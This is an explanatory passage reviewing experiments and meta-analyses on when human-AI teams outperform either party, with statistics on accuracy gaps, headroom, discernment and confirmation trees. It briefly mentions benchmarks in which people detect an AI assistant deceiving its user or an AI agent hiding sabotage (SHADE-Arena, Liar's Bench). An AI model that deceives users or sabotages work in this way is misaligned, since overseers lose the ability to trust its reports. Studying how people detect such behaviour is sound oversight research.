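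In the stock-ordering experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, people and the language model happened to score about equally well. The score was profit divided by the revenue from meeting all demand with no stock left over. People who had only an ordering formula's advice averaged 0.466 (the formula alone scored 0.376), and the language model alone averaged 0.482. When people saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before placing each order, they averaged 0.534. The researchers also took the better party's score in each of the game's three versions and averaged those scores, which gave 0.484, slightly above either party's overall average.

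In another arrangement, the language model placed the orders and people could send it written guidance every four rounds. That team scored 0.464, lower than the model working alone, so the matched parties gained from working together only in the first arrangement. Each participant played under both arrangements and without the model, with the arrangements randomly assigned to versions of the game. The two parties' standalone scores were the same throughout, so the 0.07 difference between the two kinds of team is an effect of who placed the orders and how often people could step in.

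The records of play suggest that when people had the final say, they noticed that some shipments had never arrived and ordered more. The ordering formula kept counting those shipments as stock in transit, and the language model sometimes failed to detect the problem. People also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and to the seasons.

In the version of the game where the model did best, about 70% of people working without it scored no higher than the model alone. This was also the only version in which the average individual effect was negative, at −0.012, though the uncertainty range includes zero. These results fit the idea that a strong AI leaves less room, but three versions are too few to establish a trend.

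### Changing the AI's accuracy directly

The cleanest test of the accuracy gap would change only the AI's accuracy. Li and Steyvers came close to this with their fifth AI, which was 55% accurate, about as accurate as unaided participants, and had an AUC of 0.99. They included it to see whether a less accurate AI with informative confidence could be a better adviser than a more accurate AI without it. People did better with the fifth AI than with any of the three 66%-accurate AIs that had lower AUCs.

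A comparison they did not test, between the fifth AI and the best of the 66% AIs, is more useful for the question of matching. These two AIs had the same AUC, so they differ only in accuracy.

| | AI at 66% | AI at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| People before advice | 53% | 57% |
| Gap | AI ahead by 13 | Human ahead by 2 |
| People after advice | 78% | 78% |
| After advice minus better party | +12 | +21 |
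| Predicted score after advice | 82% | 78% |

The joint gain was nine points larger with the matched AI only because the baseline was lower, and the team was no more accurate. This result, from an experiment with real participants, supports the objection to weakened AIs. It also gives limited support to the size claim, because a smaller gap did make complementarity easier to achieve.

It is less clear whether the weaker AI reduced the team's accuracy. The formula predicts a loss of about four points, but the two groups finished with the same accuracy. Each group had just over 20 people, so the true difference could be as much as five points in either direction, and the result doesn't contradict the prediction. The group with the weaker AI also happened to start four points higher.

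The AIs in this comparison were either more accurate than people or equally accurate, so it didn't test a case where people are clearly better. A fuller experiment would randomly assign people to AIs that were 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% accurate, with equally informative confidence and with errors unrelated to what people find difficult. For people who are 55% accurate and AIs with an AUC of 0.76, the formula predicts gains of about 4, 9, 3 and less than 1 point over whichever is more accurate, the human or the AI. The predicted gain is nearly the same whether the human or the AI leads by 15 points, because an ideal user doesn't favour either answer by default. If real participants gained with the 40% AI and lost with the 70% one, the difference would have to come from how people use advice, and it would be good evidence for the sign claim.

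## What the meta-analyses found

Each of these experiments covers only a few gaps between human and AI accuracy. A meta-analysis can cover many more by pooling results, though those results also differ in task, participants and AI. The claim that teams gain when the human is more accurate and lose when the AI is more accurate comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

### How the 2024 analysis worked

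The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed citations to and from the papers they accepted. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the researchers had 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a difference between a team's average score and a baseline.

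A paper qualified if it reported an original experiment in English, with scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. It also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to work out the spread. When numbers were missing, the researchers asked the paper's authors or read them off its graphs. Requiring all three scores excludes tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone.

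The experiments measured performance in different ways, including accuracy, error and the quality of written work. To pool the results, the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g, which expresses it in standard deviations of individual scores. The scores of unaided participants who judged beer reviews had a standard deviation of nine points, so a g of 0.5 on that task would be a difference of 4.5 points.

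The same gain in points gives a smaller g on a short test, because luck makes people's scores vary more. Suppose people's true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of seven points. On a 15-item test, luck raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 14 points, so a four-point gain has a g of 0.29. On a 500-item test, the standard deviation stays close to seven points, and the same gain has a g of 0.55. The conversions to points below assume a standard deviation of nine points and are only illustrations.

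The statistical model had three levels, which accounted for sampling error, real differences between results from the same experiment, and real differences between experiments. An experiment with twelve conditions therefore did not count as twelve independent experiments.

### The overall averages

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team minus human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
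| Team minus AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Team minus better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team minus worse party | +1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

If one standard deviation is nine points, the average team scored about six points above the human alone and about two points below the human or the AI alone, whichever scored higher. On average, teams therefore showed augmentation but not complementarity.

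Teams beat the human on average, and perhaps the AI too, but lost to the better of the two. This can happen because the better party varies from study to study. Suppose the human scores 60, the AI 80 and the team 76 in one study, and the human scores 80, the AI 60 and the team 78 in another. The teams average 77, while the humans and the AIs each average 70. But the better party scores 80 in each study, more than either team.

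The average loss stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out any one result, experiment or paper. They found no sign that journals had favoured particular results in the comparison with the better party, but they did in the comparison with the human alone, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high.

The results vary far more than sampling error would explain. In 140 of 315 results (44.4%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone. About three quarters of the variation was between experiments, and about a quarter was between results from the same experiment. Factors that differ between experiments, such as the task and the participants, therefore seem to matter more than what researchers usually vary within an experiment. Consistent with this, neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant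 difference.

### Splitting the results by who was ahead

Vaccaro and colleagues then divided the results by whether the human or the AI scored higher alone. They fitted one model to all the results, with this grouping as a moderator (a feature of studies that might explain why their results differ), and a separate model to each group. They added the separate models after a reviewer complained that a single average hid important information, according to the correspondence in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*.

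| | AI ahead (249 results) | Human ahead (121 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Team minus better party | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| Team minus human alone | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| Team minus AI alone | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| Team minus better party, separate models | −0.53 | +0.39 |
| Team minus human alone, separate models | +0.73 | +0.39 |

When the human outperforms the AI, the human is the better party, so comparing the team with the better party or with the human alone uses the same 121 effect sizes. The single model gives 0.46 for one comparison and 0.40 for the other only because it weights the results differently. The separate models give 0.39 for both, which is probably the better estimate of the gain.

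AI advice raised people's scores in both groups, and by almost twice as much when the AI alone scored higher than people did. Teams with a stronger AI fell short of the score they were compared with only because that score was higher.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the accuracy gaps. When the AI was ahead, teams beat the human by 0.74 and trailed the AI by 0.53, so the AI's average lead was about 1.27 standard deviations, and people closed about 58% of it. When the human was ahead, the same calculation gives an average lead of about 1.8 standard deviations. Teams in that group finished 0.4 above the human, whereas a team that settled disagreements by flipping a coin would have finished halfway between the two, about 0.9 below the human.

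These calculations are approximate because the researchers pooled each comparison separately and the standard deviations may differ. A few studies with very weak AIs could also account for much of the 1.8.

The averages allow for many exceptions. We can use the separate models to estimate how much the true effects varied within each group. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 32% of teams with a stronger AI would have gained, compared with about 71% of teams with a stronger human. Predicting a gain or a loss only from which partner was stronger would be right about seven times in ten.

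### Do better performers judge advice better?

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. The human nearly always made the final decision, so the result usually depended on that judgement. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a human who is better alone "is probably better than AI at knowing when to trust the AI". This differs slightly from the first claim because he compares the person's judgement of who should answer with the AI's, rather than with that of people who do other tasks.

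The researchers' example fits the hypothesis. People beat the AI at recognising birds but not at spotting fake hotel reviews, and their discernment in the earlier estimates was 86% for birds and 60% for reviews.

The clinical studies fit it less well. Clinicians' discernment was 58% in the ulcerative colitis study, where they were slightly more accurate than the AI, and 52% in the bleeding study, where the AI was much more accurate. That is a difference of six points, but the discernment the two teams needed differed by 13. Campagner and colleagues also report that the AI was more accurate in all four of the clinical settings where complementarity failed, and that people did not correct enough of its errors. In all seven settings, the AI's advice corrected more human errors than it caused, but clinicians in the four where complementarity failed still kept too many of their own wrong answers.

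Because people treat their own answer as the default, the same habits can produce a gain when the human is more accurate than the AI and a loss when the AI is more accurate. The pattern in the meta-analysis could therefore occur even if better performers are no better at judging advice. Both explanations could be partly right. Separating them would require data from many studies on how well people tell good advice from bad, which average scores alone don't provide.

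### What the split implies for matching

The researchers coded only whether people or the AI were more accurate, not by how much, so the split does not show whether choosing tasks on which people are more accurate is better than matching human and AI accuracy.

An invented set of results shows why that matters:

| Accuracy gap | Team minus better party |
|---|---|
| Human ahead by 20 points | +1 |
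| Human ahead by 2 points | +5 |
| AI ahead by 2 points | +4 |
| AI ahead by 20 points | −7 |

If each row represents the same number of studies, teams gain three points on average when the human is more accurate and lose 1.5 when the AI is more accurate. This is the pattern in the meta-analysis, but in the table closely matched teams gain the most, whether the human or the AI is more accurate. The real averages would fit a steady decline in gains from large human leads to large AI leads equally well, which would put closely matched teams in the middle.

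Given this split, who is ahead probably matters in some way beyond the size of the gap. If only size mattered, teams with a stronger human could do better on average only if human leads were usually narrower than AI leads. The rough figures above suggest the opposite, with an average lead of 1.8 standard deviations for humans and 1.27 for AIs.

The supplement to the 2024 paper comes closer to testing whether the size of the accuracy gap matters. It plots the human's standalone accuracy against the AI's for the 315 accuracy results, and colours each point by whether the team beat both. Most of the points where the team beat both lie where the human is more accurate than the AI, and most of the others lie where the AI is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues did not fit a curve to show how the team's gain changes as the gap widens.

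A companion plot compares the teams with the AI alone. Teams beat the AI in 165 of the 315 results and beat both the AI and the human in 140, so in 25 results they beat the AI but not the human. Of the 175 results in which teams failed to beat both, 150 (86%) were cases where the team did not beat the AI.

Since the data are open, other researchers could estimate how team gains change with the gap between human and AI accuracy, using separate slopes for human and AI leads. If the size claim is right, gains should peak near a gap of zero, whereas a literal reading of the sign claim implies a sudden drop at zero. Researchers would need to be careful about noise, because an unaided group that scores too high by luck makes the human's lead look larger and the team's gain look smaller, which would create a false link between the gap and the gain.

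The researchers also did not preregister this moderator (commit to testing it before seeing the data), though they did preregister most of the others. According to Nature Human Behaviour, they added their analysis of moderators after a reviewer of the first draft asked which features of studies go with complementarity. Unplanned tests can turn up patterns that are due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The more serious doubt is about what caused the difference.

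### Other differences between the studies

Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator in a separate model, so an apparent effect of one could be due to another. For example, teams showed a loss on decision tasks (g = −0.27) and a gain on creation tasks such as writing (g = 0.19). The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. The researchers suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do as well or better. Another possible explanation is that people outperformed the AI by more on creation tasks.

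Subtracting the team's published average margin over the AI from its average margin over the human gives a rough estimate of the AI's lead over the human in each group of studies. A negative number in that column means that people were ahead.

| Group of results | Team minus human | Team minus AI | Approximate AI lead | Team minus better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 | −0.27 |
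| Creation tasks | 0.52 | 1.07 | −0.55 | +0.19 |
| Numeric data | 0.84 | −1.05 | 1.89 | −1.08 |
| Images | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.15 | +0.07 |
| Text | 0.41 | 0.63 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Simpler machine-learning models | 0.58 | −0.32 | 0.90 | −0.59 |
| Deep-learning models | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Published in 2020 | 0.64 | −0.21 | 0.85 | −0.56 |
| Published in 2021 | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.71 | −0.47 |
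| Published in 2022 | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.24 | +0.01 |
| Published in 2023 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 | +0.11 |

Compared with the better of the human or AI alone, teams did worst in the groups where the AI had the largest average lead over humans. This partly follows from the calculation, because the team's margin over the AI also determines much of its margin over the better party. The table therefore can't show that the accuracy gap caused the other differences, only how closely task, data, type of model and year are associated with the gap.

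Results moved from losses in 2020 and 2021 to near zero in 2022 and 2023. The supplement suggests that researchers may have paid more attention to designing studies that produce complementarity. If so, some of the apparent progress could come from closer matching of human and AI accuracy rather than from better ways of working together. But the table doesn't establish that the later studies had small accuracy gaps, because an average lead near zero can also come from large human leads in some studies and large AI leads in others.

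In the results for numeric data, the AI's average lead was about 1.9 standard deviations, and teams fell 1.08 short of the better of the human and the AI. Across all the results with the AI ahead, the average lead was about 1.27 and the shortfall 0.54. The larger loss where the AI's lead was wider is consistent with the size claim, but the numeric group contains only 24 results.

### How noise hides gains near a match

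A statistical bias makes complementarity harder to detect when the human and the AI are equally accurate. Suppose each has a true accuracy of 70%, and each measured average has a standard error of two points, meaning that luck typically moves it about that far from the true value. One of the two measured averages will almost always be higher than the other, and the researchers will use the higher one as the baseline. On average, that baseline will be too high by

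2 / √π ≈ 1.1 points

If the human and the AI each have a true accuracy of 70%, a team with a true accuracy of 72% is two points better than either, but its expected measured gain is only 0.9 points.

The bias fades quickly as the true gap widens, because luck then seldom changes who is ahead:

| True gap | Average inflation of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 points | 0.4 points |
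| 5 points | 0.04 points |
| 10 points | almost nothing |

With a standard deviation of nine points, about 20 participants would give a standard error of two points. The maximum inflation would then be a g of about 0.13. That is more than half the size of the overall average of −0.23, but it applies only to results very close to a match. It cannot explain an average loss of 0.54 when the AI is ahead.

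In many experiments, only the human's average is noisy in this way, because the AI gives the same answers whoever takes part. The expected inflation of the baseline is then about 0.8 points, all of it from studies in which unaided people happened to score above the AI, where the baseline is about 1.6 points too high on average. When the AI scores higher, its score is the baseline, so luck in the human score has no effect. The bias therefore understates the gains of teams that seem to have a stronger human when the human and AI are nearly matched, and correcting for it would strengthen that part of the sign claim.

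The bias would also make a peak in gains around a zero gap look lower than it is, so the size claim may be stronger than the published results suggest. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the team with the human and with the AI separately, and claiming complementarity only if the team beats both. Using four times as many participants also halves the standard error and the bias.

### A reanalysis of feedback

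*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* used the same 370 results to examine whether teams do better when people learn the right answer after each case. Participants in the typical experiment completed about 30 items in one session, without practice items or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and these provided 98 results.

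Teams with feedback had a g of 0.12 relative to the better of the human or AI alone, and teams without it had a g of −0.17. Neither average clearly differed from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was tentative. The difference was larger in studies that explained the AI's output, where g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. People may need to find out when the AI was wrong before an explanation can help them recognise its mistakes.

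More than a third of the 98 results with feedback appear to come from one study, by Bansal and colleagues, which matched human and AI accuracy. The reanalysis lists twelve results for each of its three tasks. Only four of the ten studies with feedback, including this one, included explanations. Part of the apparent benefit of feedback may therefore come from a small accuracy gap between humans and AI, or part of the matched study's success may come from feedback.

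The reanalysis tested feedback alongside each moderator from the 2024 paper, and the direction of the effect was the same every time. Those moderators included whether the human or the AI performed better alone, but not by how much. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the data can't show whether feedback caused the improvement.

### Dividing the work in advance

In nearly all the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI and the person worked on the same decision. Only three experiments, with four effect sizes, assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in these experiments, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, was g = 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the estimate is compatible with a sizeable loss or a large gain. The individual experiments are more informative because they don't fit the sign claim.

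| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing patients in physical therapy | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts (rated out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the first experiment, as Vaccaro and colleagues describe it, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of a patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features. The AI then used that feedback and its training data to produce the assessment. The team scored six points higher than the AI alone, even though the AI alone scored 12 points higher than the therapists.

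The image system that Hemmer and colleagues built in 2023 learned both to classify images and to estimate how a person would classify them. It classified an image itself when it was more confident in its own answer than in the person's, and otherwise sent the image to the person. The AI alone was eight points ahead of the person alone, and the team was nine points ahead of the AI.

If human and AI errors were independent, both would be right on about 50% of the images and exactly one would be right on about 42%. To equal the AI alone, the team had to rely on the right party for 60% of the images in that second group. Its score of 84% implies that it did so for about 81% of them. This fits Malone's version of the hypothesis, in which the more capable party is the better judge of who should answer. When the AI is more capable, that could mean letting it assign the work.

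In the third experiment, the AI summarised a post and a person could edit the result. People working alone wrote better summaries than the AI, and slightly better ones than when they edited the AI's drafts. So teams gained in the two experiments where the AI did better alone and lost in the one where the human did, which is the reverse of the sign claim. Three experiments are too few to establish a different rule, but they suggest that the pattern in the other 366 results depends partly on the person usually making the final decision.

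In an assignment system, people never see the images that the AI handles itself, so they cannot catch its confident mistakes.

### Rare and costly errors

The 2024 paper's advice on rare but harmful errors was a reply to a reviewer of the first draft. In the correspondence that Nature Human Behaviour published, the reviewer argued that either the human or the AI usually outperforms the other on average, so working together is unlikely to improve average performance. The reviewer said that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions because of rare failures, and that an error rate of even 0.1% could cripple a software system.

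The draft covered only 25 papers and measured success as the ratio of the team's performance to the better party's. In reply, the researchers dropped the ratio, reported augmentation alongside complementarity, and added the advice on weighting errors by how serious they are. They also listed five papers in which teams beat both parties. The first was the matched study by Bansal and colleagues. It shows that gains are possible, but it also fits the reviewer's view that they are unlikely when one party dominates.

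In their reply, the researchers accept the point about harmful errors but don't resolve it. They did not rescore the pooled studies by the harm that errors cause, and most of those studies reported a single overall score. The average loss of 0.23 therefore can't show whether people prevented rare disasters.

The objection also applies to matching. Suppose a person and an AI each make 40 errors in 1,000 cases, so both are 96% accurate. One of the person's errors and five of the AI's are disastrous. If a disastrous error does 50 times as much harm as a routine one, the person's errors do 89 units of harm and the AI's do 285. Matching the two on accuracy therefore doesn't match them on harm, which is what matters to a hospital. A team that made 45 routine errors and no disastrous ones would be less accurate than either but would do only 45 units of harm.

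### Evidence from generative AI

The 2024 analysis mostly covers AIs that classify or predict. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The two analyses share almost no studies. Teams beat the human alone by 0.53 across 451 experiments. In the 54 that also scored the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 below the human or AI alone, whichever did better (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this gap to 0.20.

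AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers. It found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. The researchers consider these checks small and call for larger independent ones.

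The accuracy gap again varies with task type in the new data. The AI had a clear lead on decision tasks, but people and AI performed more alike on creation tasks. In the 2024 analysis, people seem to have been ahead on creation tasks, where teams did best. If generative AI has removed that human lead, creation tasks could help separate the two claims about the gap. Team gains should persist or grow as the AI catches up with people if the size claim is right, but disappear as the AI moves ahead if the sign claim is right.

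A planned division of work was again associated with better team results, measured against either the human alone or whichever of the human and the AI did better alone. The 2026 paper presents this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because it tested many moderators one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to split.

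Other meta-analyses cover narrower subjects. Vaccaro and colleagues cite Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of explanations in human-AI decision-making as an example of research that focuses on augmentation. To find studies for the 2026 update, they also drew on Wang and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models and Holzner and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis on creativity.

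## Item-by-item comparisons of people and recent models

The meta-analyses pool average scores, which don't show how often people were right where the AI was wrong. In some recent studies, researchers count this directly. They give the same items to people and to an AI, keep the two sets of answers separate, and sort the items by who got them right. The counts give the headroom and the required discernment without assuming that errors are independent. The researchers then test rules for choosing between the two answers to each item, such as taking the AI's answer unless its confidence is low. A computer applies the rules afterwards, so they can try hundreds of rules on the same answers.

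### A pair with a wide gap

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with 420 paid online participants on questions from nine sources. These included reading comprehension, graduate-level science, factual searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers looked for tasks on which AI clearly outperforms laypeople, which is close to the opposite of a matched design. They left out one test on which the AI scored 98.3%, used part of the remaining items to tune their rules, and kept 952 for testing. The AI's answer to each item was its most frequent one in 20 attempts, and the human answer was the majority choice of three to five people.

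| | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only the human majority right | 85 | 8.9% |
| Neither right | 211 | 22.2% |

The human majority scored 49.9% and the AI 68.9%, while a perfect choice between them would have scored 77.8%, leaving headroom of 8.9 points above the AI alone. Exactly one of them was right on 351 items, and the AI was right on 266 of those. To beat the AI alone, a team needs discernment above 75.8% (266/351), meaning it must choose the correct answer on more than that share of the 351 items. If the human majority and the AI had each been right on half of these items, headroom would have been about 18.4 points, so the 19-point accuracy gap roughly halves it.

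The best rule scored 69.3%, answering four more items correctly than the AI alone. It used the human answer only when the AI's confidence was below one threshold and people's confidence was above another. It used the human answer on nine of the 85 items that only people got right, and it must have replaced about five right AI answers with wrong human ones. Its discernment was 76.9%, barely above the requirement. The gain of four items could easily be due to chance.

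The AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. It averaged 0.65 on the items that only people got right and 0.77 on those that only the AI got right. Even the best single confidence threshold, chosen using the correct answers, would have given a score of only 69.5%.

The gap alone is a poor guide to headroom, as results for two of the tests show. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the AI led by seven points and headroom was only 5.7 points, because people and the AI were both wrong on three quarters of the items. On SHADE-Arena, where people look for hidden sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, the AI led by 16 points and headroom was 22, because exactly one of the two was right on 59% of the items.

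(The human scores may owe something to outside help and to a flaw in one test. Participants could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI entirely. On the graduate science questions, the right answer was always the first option, and people picked the first option more often than on other tests.)

### Matching on the items where the AI is unsure

Researchers can also match people and an AI within a task by keeping only the items on which the AI has low confidence. Xu and colleagues kept the 10% of items with the lowest AI confidence from most tests and the lowest 20% from one, for a total of 122 of the 952 test items. Headroom, disagreement and required discernment in the table are calculated from the published scores.

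| | All 952 items | 122 low-confidence items |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 49.9% | 35.2% |
| AI | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| Accuracy gap | 19.0 | 2.5 |
| Disagreement rate | 37% | 34% |
| Headroom | 8.9 points | 15.6 points |
| Required discernment | 76% | 54% |
| Best threshold rule | 69.3% | 41.8% |

The AI's accuracy fell by 31 points on these items and people's fell by 15, so the gap between them almost closed. Disagreement hardly changed, but headroom rose by nearly seven points. Choosing items by the AI's confidence is more practical than choosing them by whether the AI got them right, because a hospital would know the AI's confidence before anyone knew the correct diagnosis.

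Consulting people only on the 122 low-confidence items would also miss most of the possible gain, because those items include only 19 of the 85 that people got right and the AI got wrong. On the other 66, the AI was wrong without being especially unsure. The best threshold rule got five more low-confidence items right than the AI did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A separate group of 46 people answered the low-confidence items after seeing the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Individuals scored 38.3% with this help, compared with 28.4% for those without it and 37.7% for the AI. Most of the improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77%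 of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The help made people more accurate but did not increase what they could add to the AI, since always choosing correctly between the AI's answers and the majority answers of people with help would have scored 51.6%, slightly less than the 53.3% possible with unaided people.

### A pair that is nearly matched

Shi and colleagues found a much smaller gap on 3,957 items from eight datasets, all related to checking the safety of AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. The human answers, each the most common choice of three people, scored 62.5%. The scores were close partly because the researchers looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%.

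People alone were right on 12.7% of items and the AI alone on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. Exactly one was right on 28% of items, compared with 37% for the pair in the earlier study. Headroom was still larger, at 12.7 points compared with 8.9, because these items were split more evenly between people and the AI. The required discernment was 55%.

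The next table covers the 3,163 items that the researchers kept for testing. Its last three columns are calculated from their published scores.

| Task | People | AI | Gap | Disagreement rate | Headroom | Required discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive messages (Liar's Bench) | 46.9% | 46.6% | 0 | 29% | 14.6 | 50% |
| Factual searches (FACTS) | 80.4% | 81.2% | 1 | 21% | 10.0 | 52% |
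| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 71.0% | 72.8% | 2 | 24% | 10.9 | 54% |
| Refusing unsafe household tasks (SafeAgentBench) | 84.7% | 78.3% | 6 | 14% | 3.5 | 74% |
| Guessing which reply a user preferred (Attune) | 46.1% | 53.4% | 7 | 41% | 17.0 | 59% |
| Spotting sabotage (SHADE-Arena) | about 61% | 68.9% | 8 | 40% | 16.0 | 60% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 39.9% | 49.2% | 9 | 32% | 11.3 | 64% |
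| Bias and fairness (Diff-Aware) | 37.9% | 84.5% | 47 | 60% | 6.9 | 89% |

Headroom was between 10 and 15 points on the three tasks with an accuracy gap of two points or less. It was only 6.9 points on the bias and fairness questions, even though they had the highest disagreement rate in the table. With the same disagreement rate and no gap, it would have been 30 points. However, the bias and fairness test had only 58 items, and there were just four that people got right and the model got wrong.

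SafeAgentBench had the least headroom even though the accuracy gap between people and the AI was moderate. People were clearly more accurate, and the AI was seldom right when they were wrong.

Some measured headroom comes from lucky guesses, which no rule for choosing between answers could exploit. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins each score 50%, and exactly one of them is right half the time, so they have 25 points of headroom. Any rule for choosing between their answers would still score 50%, because nothing distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Liar's Bench and Attune both offer two possible answers, and people and the AI scored close to 50% on both, so much of the headroom on them may come from luck.

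Chance doesn't explain all the differences between people and the AI on individual items. In one group of Liar's Bench items, about insider trading, the AI wrongly flagged 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, while the reverse happened on only two.

None of the rules that Shi and colleagues tested consistently improved accuracy. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the more accurate side, human or AI. One of the more successful rules predicted which side was right from how much the three people agreed with each other and how much the AI's five attempts agreed. It scored 68.0% on all the test items, compared with 67.0% for the AI alone. It gained five points on factual searches but lost five on bias and fairness.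 On the household tasks it scored 79.3%, better than the AI but well below the 84.7% that people scored alone.

Matching lowers the required discernment but also makes discernment harder to achieve. In the study with the wide gap, a rule of always taking the AI's answer could reach 75.8%. With a near match, the same rule reaches only about 55%, and the rule that scored 68.0% reached about 58%. The rest has to come from recognising errors, and the available clues were only modestly informative. The AI's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73, and agreement among the three people had one of 0.64.

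The content of a question was no better a guide to whether a person or an AI should answer it. Shi and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the kinds of question on which people had beaten the AI in the earlier study, and used it to assign each new question to a person or an AI. On average, this did no better than using the AI alone.

### One person or a panel

Both studies compare the AI with a panel's vote, which is usually more accurate than one person. In the first study, individuals averaged 43.5%, six points below the majority vote. In the second, individuals averaged about 59% on the test items and panels of three averaged 64.6%, so the AI led individuals by about eight points but panels by only about two.

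The difference is largest on tasks where voting helps most. On CulturalBench, the panels trailed the AI by two points and individuals trailed it by 13. On factual searches, replacing the panel with one person widens the gap from one point to ten and raises the required discernment from 52% to 68%. A hospital where three doctors read each scan could use the panel figures, but the gap would be larger for a doctor working alone.

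Panel size can also distort comparisons between groups of people. Shi and colleagues found that their unaided panels on the factual searches initially had about seven answers per question, while the panels with AI help had about three. The larger panels scored higher because more people voted, which made the AI's help look harmful, so the researchers removed the extra answers.

### A second person to break ties

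*Confirmation trees* proposed a way to resolve disagreements between a human and an AI without relying on confidence. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, every person has accuracy H, the AI has accuracy A, and all errors are independent. The second person is then right in a share H of the disagreements, so the team's discernment is simply H:

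T = HA + H × D, where D = H(1 − A) + A(1 − H)

With people who are 70% accurate, this gives the following results. A vote of three such people would score 78.4%.

| AI alone | Tree | Tree minus better party | Tree minus vote of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.0% | 0 | −8.4 |
| 60% | 74.2% | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| 70% | 78.4% | +8.4 | 0 |
| 80% | 82.6% | +2.6 | +4.2 |
| 90% | 86.8% | −3.2 | +8.4 |

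The tree's gain over the better of the person and the AI is largest when the two are equally accurate. The gain shrinks as the gap in accuracy widens, and it shrinks faster when the AI is ahead. The tree still beats both a single person and the AI whenever the AI's accuracy is between 50% and about 84%, so a close match isn't necessary.

That comparison favors the tree, which often uses two people. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, used a harder test that also requires the tree to beat a vote of three people. In the example, the AI's accuracy must then be above 70% but below about 84%. They found that this range shrinks as errors become more correlated, and disappears when people's answers are highly correlated both with one another and with the AI's.

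They also applied the method to six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and forecasting. It beat the three-person vote by up to 10 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. These margins alone don't establish complementarity, because a tree can beat three people merely by including an AI that outperforms them.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared trees with ordinary advice, using over 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets. They built the trees afterwards from the answers of the AI and of unaided people. The trees were more accurate than advised people in every dataset, by 4.45 points overall. This advantage depends less on people and the AI being similarly accurate than on people being able to do the task. In a further comparison where the AI also explained its answers, trees did worse than advised people in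 three of 16 conditions, all involving fake hotel reviews, which unaided people could barely tell from real ones.

The pooled results allow a rough estimate of discernment. Only the AI was right in about 21% of cases and only the first person in about 13%, so matching the AI's accuracy required a discernment of about 62%. Advised people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where only it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where only they were right, a discernment of about 52%. The second person in a tree sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where only it was right but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where only the first person was right, a discernment of about 62%. On average, the trees roughly equalled the AI alone, while advised people fell short of it. The 47% figure suggests that the second person shared some of the AI's errors, since someone whose errors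 were independent of the AI's would have been right equally often in both kinds of case.

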